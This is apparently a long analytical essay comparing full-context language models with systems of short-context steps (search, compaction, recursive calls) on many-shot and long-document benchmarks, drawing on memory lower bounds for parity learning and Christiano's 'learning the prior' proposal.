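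All three models gained between three and seven points by 8,000 tokens, and less than one point after that. Even on these tasks, the 2024 models got almost all of their gain from a few dozen examples. An isolated step has room for that many, and if the closest examples are no better than the others, there is no need to search for them. It is unclear whether newer models keep improving past that point. GPT-5.2's small gains from 16 to 128 worked solutions, described earlier, don't suggest a big change, but they come from only three tasks.

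### Discarding most of the prompt

Sparse attention methods let a model attend to only some of the earlier tokens, and more recent work on them tests how much of a very long prompt a model needs to keep. In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B prompts of 128,000 tokens but let it store information on only about 32,000 of them at a time. The model read the prompt in chunks, and whenever its memory was full, a fixed policy determined what to discard. One policy kept the beginning of the prompt and the most recent tokens, while another kept the tokens that had received the most attention so far.

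The researchers fine-tuned the model with either the same policy or ordinary full attention, then tested it with the small memory. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row is a test in which the model has to find one entry in a long list of keys and values.

| Task | Full attention throughout | Recent tokens, trained this way | Recent tokens, trained with full attention | Most-attended tokens, trained this way | Most-attended tokens, trained with full attention |
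| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 94.6 | 95.8 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 33.4 |
| TREC, finer labels | 85.4 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 90.6 | 13.2 |
| NLU | 90.6 | 89.6 | 20.4 | 86.6 | 18.0 |
| Banking-77 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 17.8 | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| Clinic-150 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 12.0 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Finding one entry | 100 | 48.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 1.0 |

When training and use matched, the model could discard three quarters of the examples with little or no loss in classification. It kept the most recent tokens regardless of their similarity to the query, so the remaining examples were in effect a random quarter. These were enough because the archive has many examples for each label. In the last row, only one entry contains the answer, and accuracy fell by about half. Whether an isolated step can do without most of the material therefore depends at least as much on how redundant the material is as on whether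 the model looks things up.

When the input is redundant, a model can do well with only part of it, even on a task that seems to require all of it. In another test, the model had to name the ten most common words in a list of about 256,000 tokens. With an eighth of the tokens in memory, the models trained that way scored between 83% and 100%, depending on the policy, compared with 70% for full attention. Each common word appears 30 times and every other word three times, so an eighth of the list contains each common word about four times. A random sample of that size would therefore reveal much of the answer, and an isolated step could read one.

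The classification figures somewhat overstate how well the small memory works. Seeger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on between 1,000 and 2,600 long prompts from each classification dataset they tested, so it may already have learned much of what the categories mean. The labels in the prompts were numbers, which the researchers say a model can work out only from the examples. But if the numbering stayed the same, the model could have learned that in training too. The model also read every example once before discarding most of them, and later tokens can contain information from earlier ones.

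The sharp drop in scores in the other columns doesn't show that the discarded examples were essential either. Models trained with full attention and then run with the small memory often failed to stop writing. They filled their answers with extra numbers and nonsense, and the scoring took the most frequent number.

### Structure that no single example shows

The clearest evidence that models can combine what they read comes from a task they can't solve by looking up one example. The task uses a grid with an unrelated word in each cell, such as "lamp", "river" and "coin". A program moves at random between neighbouring cells and writes down the words it passes. Each pair of consecutive words shows only that two cells touch, so working out the shape of the grid requires combining many pairs.

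Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave such sequences to four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They measured whether the models' internal states came to reflect the grid, using the correlation between two distances for each pair of words i and j:

correlation between ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ and |xᵢ − xⱼ| + |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the model's internal representation of word i, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the word's position on the grid. The models had formed something like a map of the grid, and this correlation generally rose as the sequence got longer, which confirms an earlier finding by other researchers.

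The models often couldn't use their internal map. When the sequence was part of the text a model was writing, the model reliably continued with a word from a neighbouring cell. When the sequence was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, it often failed, although its internal map was about equally good. In a harder task, the prompt also included about ten examples of a rule such as "go two cells down", each pairing a starting word with the word two cells below it. On a four-by-four grid, the open-weight models got roughly 40% of new cases right. Some got more than 75% right when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so the difficulty was mostly in using the map rather than learning the rule.

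Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both. These did better when the words formed a line but failed almost completely on grids. When told the layout, the two Gemini models got almost everything right. When asked to describe the layout behind a sequence, they usually recognised a grid of the right size, though the lenient marking didn't require them to place any word correctly.

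The sequences were only about 1,500 tokens long, so an isolated step could read all of them. The strongest argument for the full-context reasoner is that it can form a picture of the task that no selection of examples contains. These models formed such a picture but could rarely act on it until someone wrote down the layout, which a short prompt can hold. However, the task is artificial, and developers have since replaced all the closed models in the study with newer ones, which may be able to use more of what they infer.

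### Models trained with plenty of context

These comparisons don't vary how the model was trained, which also affects how well it works as an isolated step. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight of them were from the same subject as the question.

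Increasing the number of relevant documents a model had in training improved its answers when the test question came with helpful documents. But the model did worse when it got the question alone, and documents that supported a wrong answer misled it more easily. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model stores less knowledge in its weights if the answer is usually in the text. They found a related pattern when they trained small models from scratch on long books. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, longer training windows lowered scores on general knowledge and language questions that came without supporting text. The largest of these models had only 750 million weights, so the effect may be different in frontier models.

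Such training would do the most harm to arrangement (a), in which a step gets only its subquestion. The finding also affects how to interpret experiments that test one long-context model with and without the full material. Part of the measured loss may come from training the model on prompts that included such material, and a model trained for short prompts might lose less.

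## Do short contexts with search match a long context in tests?

Short contexts with search match a long context, and often beat it, when the answer depends on a few passages that the model can find by searching. When the answer depends on nearly every line, search alone can do worse than reading the whole text, but a system that divides the text among many short calls and adds up the results can do as well. But some of the long-context scores in these comparisons look too low, and the tests involve very little learning from examples.

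### How an agent works with a short context

Belcak and colleagues make the broadest case for short contexts. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks, seven with long documents and six with long sequences of actions, and combined two techniques.

The first is selective reading, or arrangement (c), in which the document stays in a file and the model looks things up in it. One command searches the whole file and returns the matching lines with their line numbers. Another shows a passage of at most 8,000 characters (about 2,000 tokens). Only the text these commands return enters the model's context.

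The second is compaction, or arrangement (d), in which the model replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a recap. Ordinary summaries worked poorly because they gave similar weight to everything and overemphasized whatever came up often. The best recaps were briefs for the remaining work that repeated the task almost word for word, then gave the current plan and the facts needed to carry it out. The model is also instructed to include exact values, where it found each one, and approaches that have already failed.

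In the extreme version, single-action compaction, the model never sees more than the task, the recap and the result of one command.

### Searching a grammar for one word

The first question in LongBench v2, the multiple-choice benchmark mentioned earlier, asks for the translation of a Kalamang sentence. It comes with a grammar of about a million characters on 19,000 lines. Belcak and colleagues published part of the agent's work on it:

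1. The agent searched the grammar for a word from the sentence.
2. It took a line number from the results and read a passage of 36 lines there.
3. It then read further around that passage to get the surrounding grammar and examples.

At the book's average line length, 36 lines are about 1,900 characters, or 0.2% of the text. Searching is a sensible way to find out what a word means and how other sentences use it. It is easier when translating from Kalamang than into it, but it can still take some skill. If the book prints *lengetat* only in its divided form, *leng-et=at*, a search for the whole word finds nothing, and the agent has to try a shorter piece. The published trace contains only commands and selected output, so it doesn't show how the agent chose among the four translations.

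### Results on long documents

The table compares each model's baseline score with its score when it read selectively, could hold at most 16,000 tokens at a time, and started a new conversation at 12,000 tokens. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, short context | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, short context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
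| LOONG, average score | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| LOONG, perfect answers | 38.9 | 53.4 | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| RULER, recall | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

LOONG has 1,600 questions, most of which draw on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. AA-LCR has 100 questions about document sets that average 100,000 tokens. In RULER, the model must find facts hidden in long texts, follow chains of variables and identify the most common words.

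The short context costs almost nothing on LongBench v2 and helps everywhere else. However, the baselines need a closer look.

### Did the baselines read everything?

On LongBench v2, the baselines almost certainly didn't read every document in full. The documents average 104,000 words, or about 70 million tokens over 503 questions. Opus 4.5's baseline took in only 17.6 million new tokens, or 35,000 per question, and GPT-5.6 Sol's took in 9.1 million. The 108 longest documents alone would exceed 18 million tokens. The short-context agents took in slightly more new text than the baselines, at 20.4 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 9.6 million for GPT-5.6 Sol.

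Opus's baseline also reused 263 million cached tokens, which is typical of an agent that resends its growing conversation with every action. On LOONG and RULER, the baselines reused none, so the model probably received the text in a single prompt. Belcak and colleagues describe the LongBench v2 baseline as getting the entire input, but it was most likely the same kind of searching agent without the 16,000-token limit. If so, the result shows that a searching agent can manage with a small memory, but it doesn't compare searching with reading the whole document.

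RULER has a different problem. Its documents were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, so Opus 4.5, with a window of 200,000, can't have had a whole document in context. GPT-5.6 Sol's window is large enough, but its score is suspiciously low. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave the older GPT-5.4 complete RULER documents of 320,000 tokens, and it scored 95.4% on a sample of 65 questions. Something in the set-up probably lowered the newer model's score.

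LOONG is a better comparison. The baselines took in 170,000 tokens per question, about what we'd expect if they read everything, but wrote only roughly 190 tokens per question for Opus and 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The short-context agents wrote about 4,200 and 8,600. Some of that was commands and recaps, but the agents also had much more opportunity to reason. Reasoning alone can raise scores on long documents. On LongBench v2 (Bai et al., 2024), o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, beat GPT-4o by 7.6 points. Part of the gain on LOONG may therefore come from extra reasoning rather than from the length of the context.

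### How much of LongBench v2 is learning from examples?

Bai and colleagues include 81 questions on long in-context learning. Forty concern user guides for devices and software, 20 are the translation questions mentioned earlier, and 21 require the model to classify something by following a long list of labelled examples. Providing the accompanying material raised GPT-4o's score on these 81 questions from 32.1% to 58.0%; guessing would score 25%.

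Belcak and colleagues report scores only for the whole benchmark. If a short context had made a model miss five more of the 21 many-shot questions, its total would have dropped by one point, and a few gains elsewhere could have offset that. Overall, Opus fell from 68.0% to 67.6%, a difference of two questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained nine questions. Even a separate many-shot score would be imprecise, since each question would be worth almost five points.

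The benchmark also leaves out the questions for which search should work worst. Its designers told the question writers to avoid anything that required counting large numbers. They also had reviewers look for the answers with search tools, and rejected questions that a person could answer within three minutes. The remaining questions are hard, but many of them probably depend on a small part of the text. Belcak and colleagues also conclude that the tasks need little information however long the input is, because their agents' conversations stayed about the same length as the documents grew.

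An older test in the same benchmark used arrangement (b), in which another step chooses the passages. Bai and colleagues cut each document into 512-token chunks and gave the model those most similar to the question. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with 32,000 tokens of chunks than with its full 128,000-token window. GPT-4o, the stronger model, did best with 128,000 tokens of chunks, but still scored 0.6 points lower than it did without retrieval. Among these 2024 models, at least, the stronger one made better use of more text.

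### One action at a time

Belcak and colleagues tested single-action compaction on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix reported bugs in real software, and in Terminal-Bench it must complete tasks on a command line. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model | Full history | One action per context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
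| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 84.3 |

The longest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol's loss is three tasks and Opus's gain is four. None of these differences means much, but it's still surprising that a model can do this work while keeping only a recap after each command.

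In these tasks, the model can use saved files as well as the recap. When it edits a program, the edited file stays on the computer, and the model can open it in the next conversation. Reading a thousand labelled examples leaves no comparable record unless the model writes down what it learned.

Compaction did worst on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Both models scored lower with compaction at all four lengths tested, Opus by 1.3 to 3.7 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.5 to 3.3. The baseline also searched for its articles, so the comparison mainly measures what the model loses when a recap replaces its history. The losses are small, and all eight comparisons rely on the same two baseline runs, but they occur on a task that requires the model to combine what it has read.

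Smaller models can fail almost every task when their context is short. Qwen 3 Coder Next solved 53.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with its full history and 3.6% with a 16,000-token limit, because its long-winded attempts left too little room for progress between recaps. Qwen 3.6 27B's score fell by less than four percentage points at the same limit.

### The coin-toss objection

Belcak and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a task that defeats compaction. Suppose an agent tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of a particular toss. A fixed-length recap can't hold an ever-growing list of results, so eventually the agent will be unable to answer.

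Their reply is to save every message in a file the agent can search. The agent then looks up the toss it needs, so the problem becomes finding a short answer in a long document. They distinguish between information that has to be in the context and information the model can fetch when needed.

The reply works for coin tosses because the agent knows which entry to fetch, or can count the heads with a one-line program. A harder case is a file whose entries the agent must understand before it can count them, such as 10,000 customer messages that include an unknown number of complaints about fees. No search term finds all the complaints, and reading the messages one after another fills the context.

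Belcak and colleagues write that their evidence leaves open whether some tasks benefit from a long context, and that it doesn't prove every task can be solved with a short one. They also appeal to Alan Turing's account of computation, in which a machine can compute anything computable while reading only a bounded amount at a time. But Turing's account shows only that a suitable procedure exists, and a model still has to find it and carry it out without too many mistakes.

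### Counting things that no search can find

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this harder kind. Amanda Bertsch, who led the work, also led the 2024 many-shot study described earlier. Her team took ten classification datasets of the sort that researchers use for in-context learning, removed the labels, and gave each item a date and a user number. A model must then answer questions about the whole collection, such as naming the most common category, comparing what different users wrote, or saying whether a category became more frequent after a certain date.

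One of the datasets is TREC, the collection of questions sorted by type of answer. "Which mountain is the highest in Africa?" counts as a question about a location, but it doesn't contain the word "location", so a search for that word would miss it. The model has to classify nearly every line and then add up the results. For questions with a numerical answer y, a model that answers ŷ gets partial credit:

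score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

An answer that is off by one gets 75%, and one that is off by ten gets about 6%.

On OOLONG, most models scored below 50% on texts of 128,000 tokens. Adding the correct labels to the text raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the models mostly failed at keeping track of the items and adding them up, rather than at classifying them. With texts of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and often responded that the task was impossible, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before answering in 64% of cases. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model given the full text couldn't take it in.

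The second half of the benchmark uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times a character cast a spell. For this half, Bertsch and colleagues did compare search with reading the full text, by giving GPT-5 a BM25-based search tool and the ability to run code. With these tools, it scored 16 points lower than when it read the full text of one transcript, about 55,000 tokens, and 18 points lower when there were two transcripts. The agent could take only five steps, and it might have done better with more. Still, this is the clearest case here of a long context beating search, and the texts were not very long.

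Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that, for the first half of the benchmark, a program could avoid the difficulty by asking a model to classify each item separately and then counting the answers itself. This approach wouldn't work as easily for the transcripts, because players discuss the same event for many turns or go back and change it later.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that can find this solution by itself. It stores the long text as a variable in a programming session and at first gives the main model only basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few lines. The main model writes code that reads parts of the text and can call a model on any slice, as often as needed. The main model gets back only a short extract of what the code prints. To count the location questions, it can write a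 loop that sends each line to a separate call, stores the answers and adds them up.

The table shows results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls inside the code. Each BrowseComp-Plus question requires several documents from a set of a thousand, which totals 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues added, the task is to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

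| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole text in the prompt | didn't fit | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no further model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code with model calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code with model calls, three levels deep | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

When the answer is in a few documents, searching with code is nearly enough. On OOLONG, code search alone scored eight points lower than reading the whole text. The model couldn't make further calls, so it had to guess categories from keywords. Once it could pass lines to other calls, it scored twelve points higher than with the whole text in its prompt. OOLONG had only 50 questions, so these gaps could be partly luck. The gap on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to be luck, even with 20 questions. The scores in the compaction row may be too low, because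 a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money.

The results depend heavily on how well the main model divides up the work. Zhang and colleagues found that showing the model examples of good decompositions improved its OOLONG scores considerably, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% with the system. With hints on how to split the problems, it solved 65.6%. This fits Ought's early doubt about whether anyone can find the right way to combine small tasks.

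More levels of calls don't always help. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0% with one level to 26.0% with two, because the model made many coding errors and each additional level multiplied them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reran some of the experiments with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and reported redundant calls, malformed answers, long delays and runaway token use.

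### A small model that calls itself

Sandlund asked whether a model could learn to divide up a document without a programming environment. He gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, just two tools. One reads a stretch of the document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model with whatever instruction the first copy writes. Each copy can hold 8,000 tokens and returns only its final answer, so its reading and reasoning never reach the copy that called it.

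Without training, models used these tools badly. Some tried to read everything themselves or passed on the original question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 delegated sensibly but far too much, spending $300 on a 100-question test. Sandlund therefore trained his model on worked demonstrations of two main strategies. For totals, a copy splits its part of the document in half and gives each half to a new copy, until the pieces are small enough to read. The copies then pass their counts back up to be added together. If the lowest copies read 5,000 tokens each, a 320,000-token document takes six rounds of halving and 64 readers. When order matters, as in a running total, each copy reads the next stretch, updates the result and hands it to another copy along with the rest of the document.

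The table compares the trained model with GPT-5.4, which read each whole document in a million-token context window. The scores are percentages on the classification half of OOLONG.

| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Small model, 8,000 tokens per call | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 22.6 |
| 20,000 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 22.5 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
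| 80,000 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 18.1 |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | 46.4 | 19.1 |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 16.1 |

On documents of more than 40,000 tokens, Sandlund's model was ahead of GPT-5.4 at one of the three lengths tested and behind at the other two, once by nine points. Sandlund concludes that his model performs as well as GPT-5.4 on these documents. He could be right, because each score rests on only 30 questions and the margin of error is well over ten points. It's still impressive that a small model came this close with less than 1% of the context. The demonstrations used documents of at most 14,000 tokens, so the strategy also carried over to much longer ones.

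Sandlund didn't train the model on OOLONG's own questions, but the training tasks resembled them. They included 880 problems in which the model had to classify items from seven labelled datasets and count them.

It also failed at one kind of counting, RULER's common-words task, in which the model has to name the most frequent words in a long list. Its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Each copy passed a shortened tally to the copy above it. A word that is common overall may not stand out in any one section of the list, and if the bottom copies drop it, the copies above can't recover it.

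### How isolated are these systems?

Most of these systems are versions of arrangement (c), in which the model searches a store itself, often combined with (d), the chain of notes.

| System | What a single call sees | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective reading | The question and the passages it looks up | (c) |
| Selective reading with compaction | The same, plus a recap of earlier work | (c) and (d) |
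| Single-action compaction | The task, a recap and one result | (d), with (c) for reading |
| Recursive Language Models, main model | Facts about the text and extracts that its own code prints | (c) |
| Recursive Language Models, lowest calls | A slice and an instruction from the main model's code | (b) |
| Sandlund's model, halving | An instruction and whatever part of the document it reads | (c) |
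| Sandlund's model, in order | The same, plus a running result | (c) and (d) |

None of them is strictly isolated in the sense of (a), where a step receives only its subquestion. The closest are the lowest calls in Recursive Language Models, which receive only a slice of the text and can't look anything up. But the main model chooses that slice and writes the accompanying instruction. Sandlund's copies are less isolated than the halving suggests, because any of them could read any part of the document. Only their training and instructions keep them to their own part.

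### Would the same systems work for many-shot tasks?

OOLONG uses the same kind of data as many-shot tests but removes what the model would have to learn. It names the categories in the prompt, uses tasks chosen to be easy without examples, and leaves out the few items that two cheaper models both got wrong. A call given a single line can therefore classify it correctly from general knowledge. At the bank, each call would also need the bank's distinction between "card not working" and "lost or stolen card", which is in the archive.

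None of the main benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues or Sandlund used tests learning from labelled examples, so the closest evidence remains the 21 questions in LongBench v2. To sort a bank message, the main model in such a system might ask every call to report the most similar messages in its part of the archive, with their labels, and then decide. This would retrieve messages by meaning rather than by shared words, and it should work at least as well as BM25 did on the classification tasks, but with much more computation. If the task depends on a pattern across the whole archive, each call would instead have to describe in words what it had learned from its part.

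## Can what many examples teach be written down for isolated steps?

Some lessons fit into a note much shorter than the examples that teach them, and a chain of isolated steps can build up that note while reading the examples. But a proof shows that chains passing short notes cannot find at least one kind of rule, even though the rule itself is short. What a model learns from labelled messages or translated sentences probably falls between these two cases, and alignment researchers have argued for years about how much of it anyone can put into words.

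### Fifty unknown weights

Suppose an output y depends on 50 inputs, each with a fixed but unknown weight:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀

Each example contains 51 numbers, the 50 inputs and the exact output, and supplies one equation for the weights. A step that can hold 20 examples therefore has 20 equations for 50 unknowns. Infinitely many sets of weights fit those equations, and they give different outputs for almost any new input. If the inputs are random and spread evenly in all directions, the best guess from 20 examples leaves 60% of the variation in new outputs unexplained. Retrieving the 20 examples most like the query helps somewhat, but still supplies only 20 equations.

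A full-context reasoner needs 50 examples, provided they are independent (no example's inputs are a combination of the others'). A chain of steps, as in arrangement (d), can manage with the same 50. Each step adds its own examples to two sets of running sums and passes on the totals:

Aᵢⱼ = sum of xᵢxⱼ over all examples so far

bᵢ = sum of y·xᵢ over all examples so far

Because y is a weighted sum of the inputs, the totals satisfy

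bᵢ = Aᵢ₁w₁ + Aᵢ₂w₂ + … + Aᵢ,₅₀w₅₀

for each of the 50 values of i. Once the chain has seen 50 independent examples, the last step can solve these 50 equations for the weights. The table A has 2,500 entries, but Aᵢⱼ equals Aⱼᵢ, so only 1,275 are distinct. With the 50 numbers in b, the note contains 1,325 numbers. Three steps are enough, reading 20, 20 and 10 examples.

A note containing the running sums saves little room here, since its 1,325 numbers take as much room as 26 examples. A step with room for the note and 20 new examples could almost hold all 50 examples at once. The running sums are much more useful when the outputs contain random errors. Finding the weights accurately may then take thousands of examples, and the same 1,325 numbers are enough to calculate the best-fitting weights for any number of them. Storing 10,000 examples in full would take 510,000 numbers.

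If the data has no errors, shorter notes also work. A step can use each example to express one weight in terms of those still unknown. After k examples, the notes hold k × (51 − k) numbers, at most 650. Or a step can pass on only its current guess at the 50 weights, and the next step changes that guess as little as possible to fit its own 20 examples. Each step then removes, on average, 40% of the remaining squared error.

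| What each step passes on | Numbers | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only its own prediction for the query | 1 | about 3,000, for 1% error |
| A current guess at the weights | 50 | about 180, for 1% error |
| The simplified equations | up to 650 | 50, exact |
| The running sums | 1,325 | 50, exact |
| The examples themselves | 2,550 | 50, exact |

"1% error" means that 1% of the variation in new outputs remains unexplained, assuming evenly spread inputs. In the first row, the steps don't form a chain. Their predictions are averaged, and the average is multiplied by 2.5 because 20 examples recover on average only 40% of the true output. So in this problem, learning with a shorter note requires more examples but is always possible.

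All these notes depend on knowing in advance that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If it depends instead on products of pairs of inputs, there are 1,275 products, counting squares, and their running sums take 814,725 numbers. The shorter note would be useless here because, if each input is as likely to be positive as negative, the totals in b tend to cancel out, as if the inputs had no effect. By the time anyone noticed, the chain would have discarded the examples and would have to read them all again. Sandlund's small model lost common words from its tallies in a similar way.

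At the bank, nobody knows beforehand what the note should contain. A step could count how often each word occurs under each label, and the counts would show later steps that "top-up" usually points to one of a few labels. But word counts can't separate "my card works but the app doesn't" from "the app works but my card doesn't", which contain the same words.

### A rule that short notes can't find

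In parity learning, the rule is a secret string of n bits. Each example consists of a random n-bit string and a one-bit answer. The answer is 1 if the secret and the example's string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For instance, if the secret is 1011, the answer for 1100 is 1 and the answer for 0011 is 0.

This is also a problem of unknown weights, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A learner that stores about n examples can solve it quickly, just as the full-context reasoner solves the 50 equations. Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that a learner with much less memory, fewer than n²/25 bits, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager had conjectured a bound of this kind. Before Raz's proof, nobody had ruled out fast learning for any problem, even with a memory no larger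 than a single example.

For a secret of 1,000 bits, each example takes 1,001 bits to store, so the threshold of 40,000 bits is enough memory for about 40 examples. A careful version of the equation-solving method needs about n²/4 bits, enough for about 250 examples, and the theorem doesn't cover the range in between. A learner that tries every possible secret in turn needs little more than n bits of memory but exponentially many examples. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with n, so it gives no exact number of examples for n = 1,000.

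A note of 50 weights can improve step by step because slightly wrong weights give slightly wrong outputs. This doesn't work for parity, where a secret with one wrong bit gives the right answer for exactly half of all strings, the same as tossing a coin. The learner can't refine a rough guess, so it has to carry the equations themselves.

Raz first considers learners whose memory always represents a set of equations. To reach a particular state whose equations narrow the secret down far enough, a learner has to read examples that happen to match those equations. The chance of a further match at each reading is exponentially small in n, and the learner needs a number of matches proportional to n, so the chance of reaching any one such state is exponentially small in n². A memory of fewer than n²/25 bits has so few states that the combined chance of reaching one of these is still small. The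 hardest part of the proof is showing that a learner can't avoid this limit by using its memory in a less orderly way.

The result applies to arrangement (d) however capable each step is, because it restricts only memory and allows unlimited computation. Everything in a step's context counts towards the memory limit, including the new examples it reads, because a learner that keeps several examples in view is storing them. A chain below the limit also can't make useful predictions. Raz uses this for encryption: two people who share the secret can hide a message bit by combining it with the answer for an agreed random string. An eavesdropper whose memory is below the limit, and who has seen fewer than exponentially many earlier strings and answers, can predict the next answer barely better than by guessing.

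According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), the bound holds even for a learner that only has to approximate the rule, and later work extended it to secrets that contain few 1s. Researchers have also proved limits for more familiar kinds of rule, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They haven't established exactly how much memory those rules require.

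### When the examples can be read again

Raz's theorem assumes that a learner can't return to an example it hasn't stored. This needn't hold for a bank, whose archive stays on disk. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a result by Sumegha Garg, Ran Raz and Avishay Tal for learners that read the same examples twice. With memory well below n^1.5 bits, such a learner needs at least 2^(c√n) examples for some constant c. This is more than any polynomial in n, though far less than in the one-pass case. Nobody knew an efficient two-pass method that used much less than n² bits, so the real memory limit could have been higher. The 2023 paper also gives tighter limits for any fixed number of passes.

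Those limits disappear if the number of readings can grow with n. Wiedemann's algorithm, a standard method for solving large systems of equations, repeatedly multiplies the whole table of examples by a single string of numbers. It needs working memory roughly proportional to n rather than n², but it reads the table 2n or 3n times. For a 1,000-bit secret, that means a few thousand readings. A step that can reread the store, as in arrangement (c), can therefore find a rule that a one-way chain of notes of the same size can't.

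The theorem also doesn't establish whether language models learn parities from their prompts. A model with 1,000 such examples in its context window has the information it needs, but it would still have to solve 1,000 equations, and the many-shot results described earlier don't suggest that models do this just by reading the examples. If the full-context reasoner also fails, isolating the steps loses nothing. Raz's result proves that a loss is possible for some rules, but customer messages may not contain rules like these.

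Finding a rule can also take far more memory than writing it down. The secret in this case is 1,000 bits long, about the length of one example, so any isolated step can use it once someone has found it. The next proposal has a computer do the search and gives people only the finished note.

### Searching for the best note

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, considers a set of examples D that is too large for a person to read, perhaps billions of items, and a set of new cases D*. The usual approach is to train a neural network on D and apply it to D*. He worries that if the new cases differ from the old ones, the network's answers depend on quirks of how it was trained and not on what a sensible person would have concluded from the data. His alternative is to search for Z, a few pages of background material, that gets the highest score on

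log Prior(Z) + sum over all (x, y) in D of log P(y given x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds Z before looking at the examples. P(y given x, Z) is the probability that the person gives to the correct output y after reading the input x and taking Z as true. For the bank, Z might be a guide to the 77 labels, and the search would work like this:

1. People judge how plausible various guides are.
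2. They read a guide and one archived message, and say how likely each label is if the guide is right.
3. A model learns to predict both kinds of judgment, because people can't make millions of them.
4. A search looks for the guide with the highest total score, while the model keeps learning to predict judgments about the current guide.
5. People use the winning guide to label a random sample of new messages, and another model learns to label the rest as they would.

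Each judgment in step 2 is an isolated step with a short context that needs to hold only one example. All the learning from the archive as a whole happens in the search.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In her example, every husky in the original set of dog photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photograph mean "husky". That rule fits the original photographs as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. People find the second rule much more plausible, so the prior selects it.

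The prior can decide between the rules only if they fit the data about equally well. Suppose people give the wolf rule a prior of one in 100 and the snow rule one in a million, which puts the wolf rule 9.2 points ahead in natural logarithms. If both rules give the correct label a probability of 95% on each of 1,000 photographs, the wolf rule stays 9.2 points ahead. If the snow rule gives 96%, it gains 10.5 points on the wolf rule and scores higher overall. A better guide would say that huskies look like wolves and that these photographs happen to show them on snow. People could then see that the snow doesn't matter for the new photographs, but the search would have to find that guide first.

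### Problems with the search and the text

Christiano names two main problems with the basic version. One is that finding Z may be much harder than training a network directly. Parity is an extreme case. The formula would pick out the right secret as soon as it was tried, since that secret gets every example right and every other secret gets about half of them right. But the scores of the wrong secrets don't show which are closer, so they can't guide a search. Finding the 50 weights is easy because the score rises steadily as the guess improves. Scores for written guides don't change as smoothly, because a small change in wording can make a large difference or none. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose guides, or changes to the current one, and training a model to imitate how they explore.

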